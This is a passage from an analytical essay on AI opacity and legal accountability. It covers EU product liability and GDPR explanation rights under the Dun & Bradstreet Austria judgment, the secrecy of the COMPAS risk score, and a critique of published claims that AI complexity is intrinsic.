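People normally cannot sue a company under an EU directive until their country has turned it into national law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to do this for the Product Liability Directive. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by the summer of 2026, and twelve other countries had drafts. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

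The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but many of the harms that people fear from opaque AI, such as being refused a loan, fall outside it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have led to renewed calls for such rules.

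### Explaining an automated decision

When a company makes a decision entirely by automated means and it seriously affects someone, such as refusing her a loan, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators wrote that "complexity is no excuse for failing to provide information to the data subject". They wrote this in a footnote, after stating in the main text that companies need not disclose the full algorithm.

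The main judgment on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached this rating, the agency said it had weighted certain data about her equally. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was untrue.

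The agency argued that its method was a trade secret, not that it was too complex to explain. If equal weighting had been the whole method, the score would have been little more than an average, and the customer could have checked it herself.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The company must do this even if the operations are complex. The "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" is not enough, nor is a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

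Complexity is therefore a reason not to offer an algorithm as an explanation, but it is not a reason to withhold an explanation altogether. Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, had made both points before the judgment. He considered algorithms too complex for people without technical expertise, and concluded that companies need not disclose them. But some algorithms are simple. Anyone could read a lending formula with three terms, and it might be the best explanation available. The Court worded its judgment more carefully, rejecting only *complex* formulas as explanations.

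The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A company can do this even with an opaque network, by changing her data and running the network again. It might find that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two years longer. The hardness that Barceló and colleagues proved applies here only if the company looks for the *smallest* such change. The answer gives her something to dispute, though it does not explain why her address matters to the result.

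Explaining a decision is harder when a company uses a network that its own engineers do not understand. The explanation must be short and clear and also describe what the company actually did, but a short account of a large network is likely to be wrong in places. The judgment does not deal with this case. Since complexity does not remove the duty to explain, the company may have to use a model it can explain or let a person make the decision. The rules could also change. In February 2026 the EU data protection bodies EDPB and EDPS (2026) called for clarification of proposed amendments to the GDPR's provision on automated decisions.

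In both areas, the law puts most of the burden of opacity on the company that chose the system, but complexity has different effects depending on who has to prove or explain something. When an injured person has to prove her case, the difficulty of proof counts in her favour. A company that has to explain its automated decision is still responsible for doing so, however difficult that is.

### COMPAS and secrecy

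Secrecy can easily be mistaken for complexity. In a section on algorithmic complexity, *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) mentions the risk score COMPAS as an example of an opaque system. But public information about COMPAS suggests that its formulas are simple. Northpointe, its developer, published a guide that describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five quantities: the person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, record in work and education, and history of breaking rules such as bail conditions. The guide does not give the weights, but anyone who had them could work out by hand how much each quantity added to the score.

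Eric Loomis objected that he could not check how COMPAS had calculated a score that a judge saw before sentencing him. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS if they received a written warning about its limits, including the company's refusal to disclose how it calculates the scores.

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York. A parole board refused to release him after COMPAS rated him high risk. He found that an official had answered one of the questions about him incorrectly, but he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score. With a published formula, he could have corrected the answer and recalculated his score.

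Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to understand from those that a company keeps secret. She puts COMPAS in the second group, and uses her short rule for predicting new arrests to argue that courts never needed a complicated model. She also points out that long questionnaires lead to mistakes, and the COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions. If officials get 1 per cent of answers wrong, about three questionnaires in four will contain at least one error, although not every answer affects every score.

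Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Buyers could then see whether the complexity, or the secrecy, brought any benefit.

Secrecy also makes it hard to establish what kind of model COMPAS is. Rudin and two colleagues later tried to reconstruct it from scores given to defendants in Florida. The scores did not seem to depend on age in the straightforward way the company's guide describes, so the real formula could be more complicated than the guide suggests, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing it.

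### Responsibility for systems that nobody understands

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) that policymakers should not accept that some systems are necessarily inscrutable. People build every system for a purpose, choose its data and decide that it is good enough to use. An investigator can ask what they assumed and how they tested the system, and compare its inputs with its results. In Kroll's view, systems become black boxes largely because the people who control them prevent others from examining them.

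In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford criticise descriptions of deep learning as both mysterious and extraordinarily accurate, as if a network could detect truths about people by means that nobody can explain. They call this "enchanted determinism". One of their examples is research on guessing sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. A reader who is impressed by the accuracy and told that the method cannot be explained may not ask who chose the photographs or what the network relied on. Campolo and Crawford argue that such descriptions protect developers from having to answer for their systems.

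They accept that researchers lack a theory of why deep learning works so well. Kroll goes further, claiming that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms. AlgZoo's 432-weight network is strong evidence against this, because its own developers could not explain most of its units. Disclosure alone would not let people understand large networks, as the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights shows.

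Kroll's main argument does not depend on that claim, because someone can be responsible for using a machine without understanding how it works. The manufacturer of the insulin pump may be unable to explain a dose, but it can say which patients it tested the pump on, how often the pump failed and why it considered that rate acceptable. Tran compares this with medicines, which regulators judge by trials and later monitoring, even when scientists do not fully know how a drug works. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company for failing to do such tests.

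### Three public statements

Three recent publications give very different answers to the four questions that anyone can put to a claim about complexity and opacity.

Tran, a researcher at the London School of Economics, describes opacity as "intrinsic to the mathematical and representational complexity of these systems". In the United Nations University article *Rational Opacity* (2026), the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that not even the engineers can fully explain some of the most important decisions in public life. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) write in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a German Informatics Society report, that the "inherent unpredictability" of some models introduces opacity. Only Tran uses the word "complexity" for the AI systems themselves, but the other two sources also treat opacity as part of the technology.

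| | Tran | United Nations University | Schön and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is complex? | The model, its training data and the training process | Deep learning and other AI systems in general | Some AI models |
| By what measure? | Number of parameters, nonlinearity and dense connections | None | How unpredictable they are |
| For whom? | Apparently everyone, even with full access to the weights | Everyone, including the engineers | Not stated |
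| What does it prevent? | Tracing the causes of a particular output | Explaining a decision and appealing against it | Foreseeing what a model will do |

Tran's statement has the most evidence behind it, but not all of that evidence supports the word "intrinsic". One example is the model that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. The researchers who trained it deliberately chose pictures of wolves in snow to test whether a tool for explaining models would reveal the problem, and it did. Tran also writes that modern models' predictions cannot be reproduced because the models choose their outputs partly at random. But a developer who records the random numbers can usually repeat a run, so this difficulty comes largely from poor record-keeping.

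A better piece of evidence is that different tools can give contradictory accounts of why a model produced the same output. This shows that the tools are unreliable, though not that no explanation exists. Tran's next section also describes opacity that companies choose. Tesla, for example, uses a single opaque network for driving instead of separate modules that engineers could check one at a time. Cost matters too, since networks like OpenAI's sparse ones are expensive to train. A more precise version of Tran's statement would be:

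Experts who have all the weights of a large neural network usually cannot say why it gave a particular output, because most of its units have no known meaning and many affect one another. Developers could make some networks easier to explain, but this would cost much more or require a different design. Many companies also keep their weights and training data secret.

Marwala's examples are loans, welfare benefits and parole. He does not name a system used for any of them, so readers cannot check whether its engineers really were unable to explain it. In lending and criminal justice, simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones. The best-known score used in parole decisions, COMPAS, is secret. A person whom such a system turns down may have no way to appeal, as Marwala says, but the cause could be a supplier's contract or an agency that never asked for a model its staff could read.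 The evidence supports a narrower claim:

Some public bodies use systems whose decisions they cannot explain to the people affected. Before a public body accepts that nobody could explain these decisions, it should say whether the supplier is withholding the method and whether anyone has tried a simpler model.

Schön and colleagues connect opacity with unpredictability, but a system can have one without the other, as the logistic map and Creel's example of the election model show. Surprising behaviour may also come from too little testing. For example, a waste-sorting system's mistakes on a new type of packaging may surprise its operators, but a test with that packaging would have revealed them.

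The same report also mentions "corporate opacity" as a reason why its estimates of environmental harm cannot be precise. This is secrecy, and has nothing to do with how a network computes. The two problems need separate sentences:

Developers cannot foresee everything that some AI models will do, but more testing would reveal some of it in advance. Companies also publish too little information for outsiders to calculate AI's environmental harm precisely.

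Explaining the models would do little to fill the second gap, because a company can measure how much electricity and water its data centres use without knowing why a model gave any of its answers.
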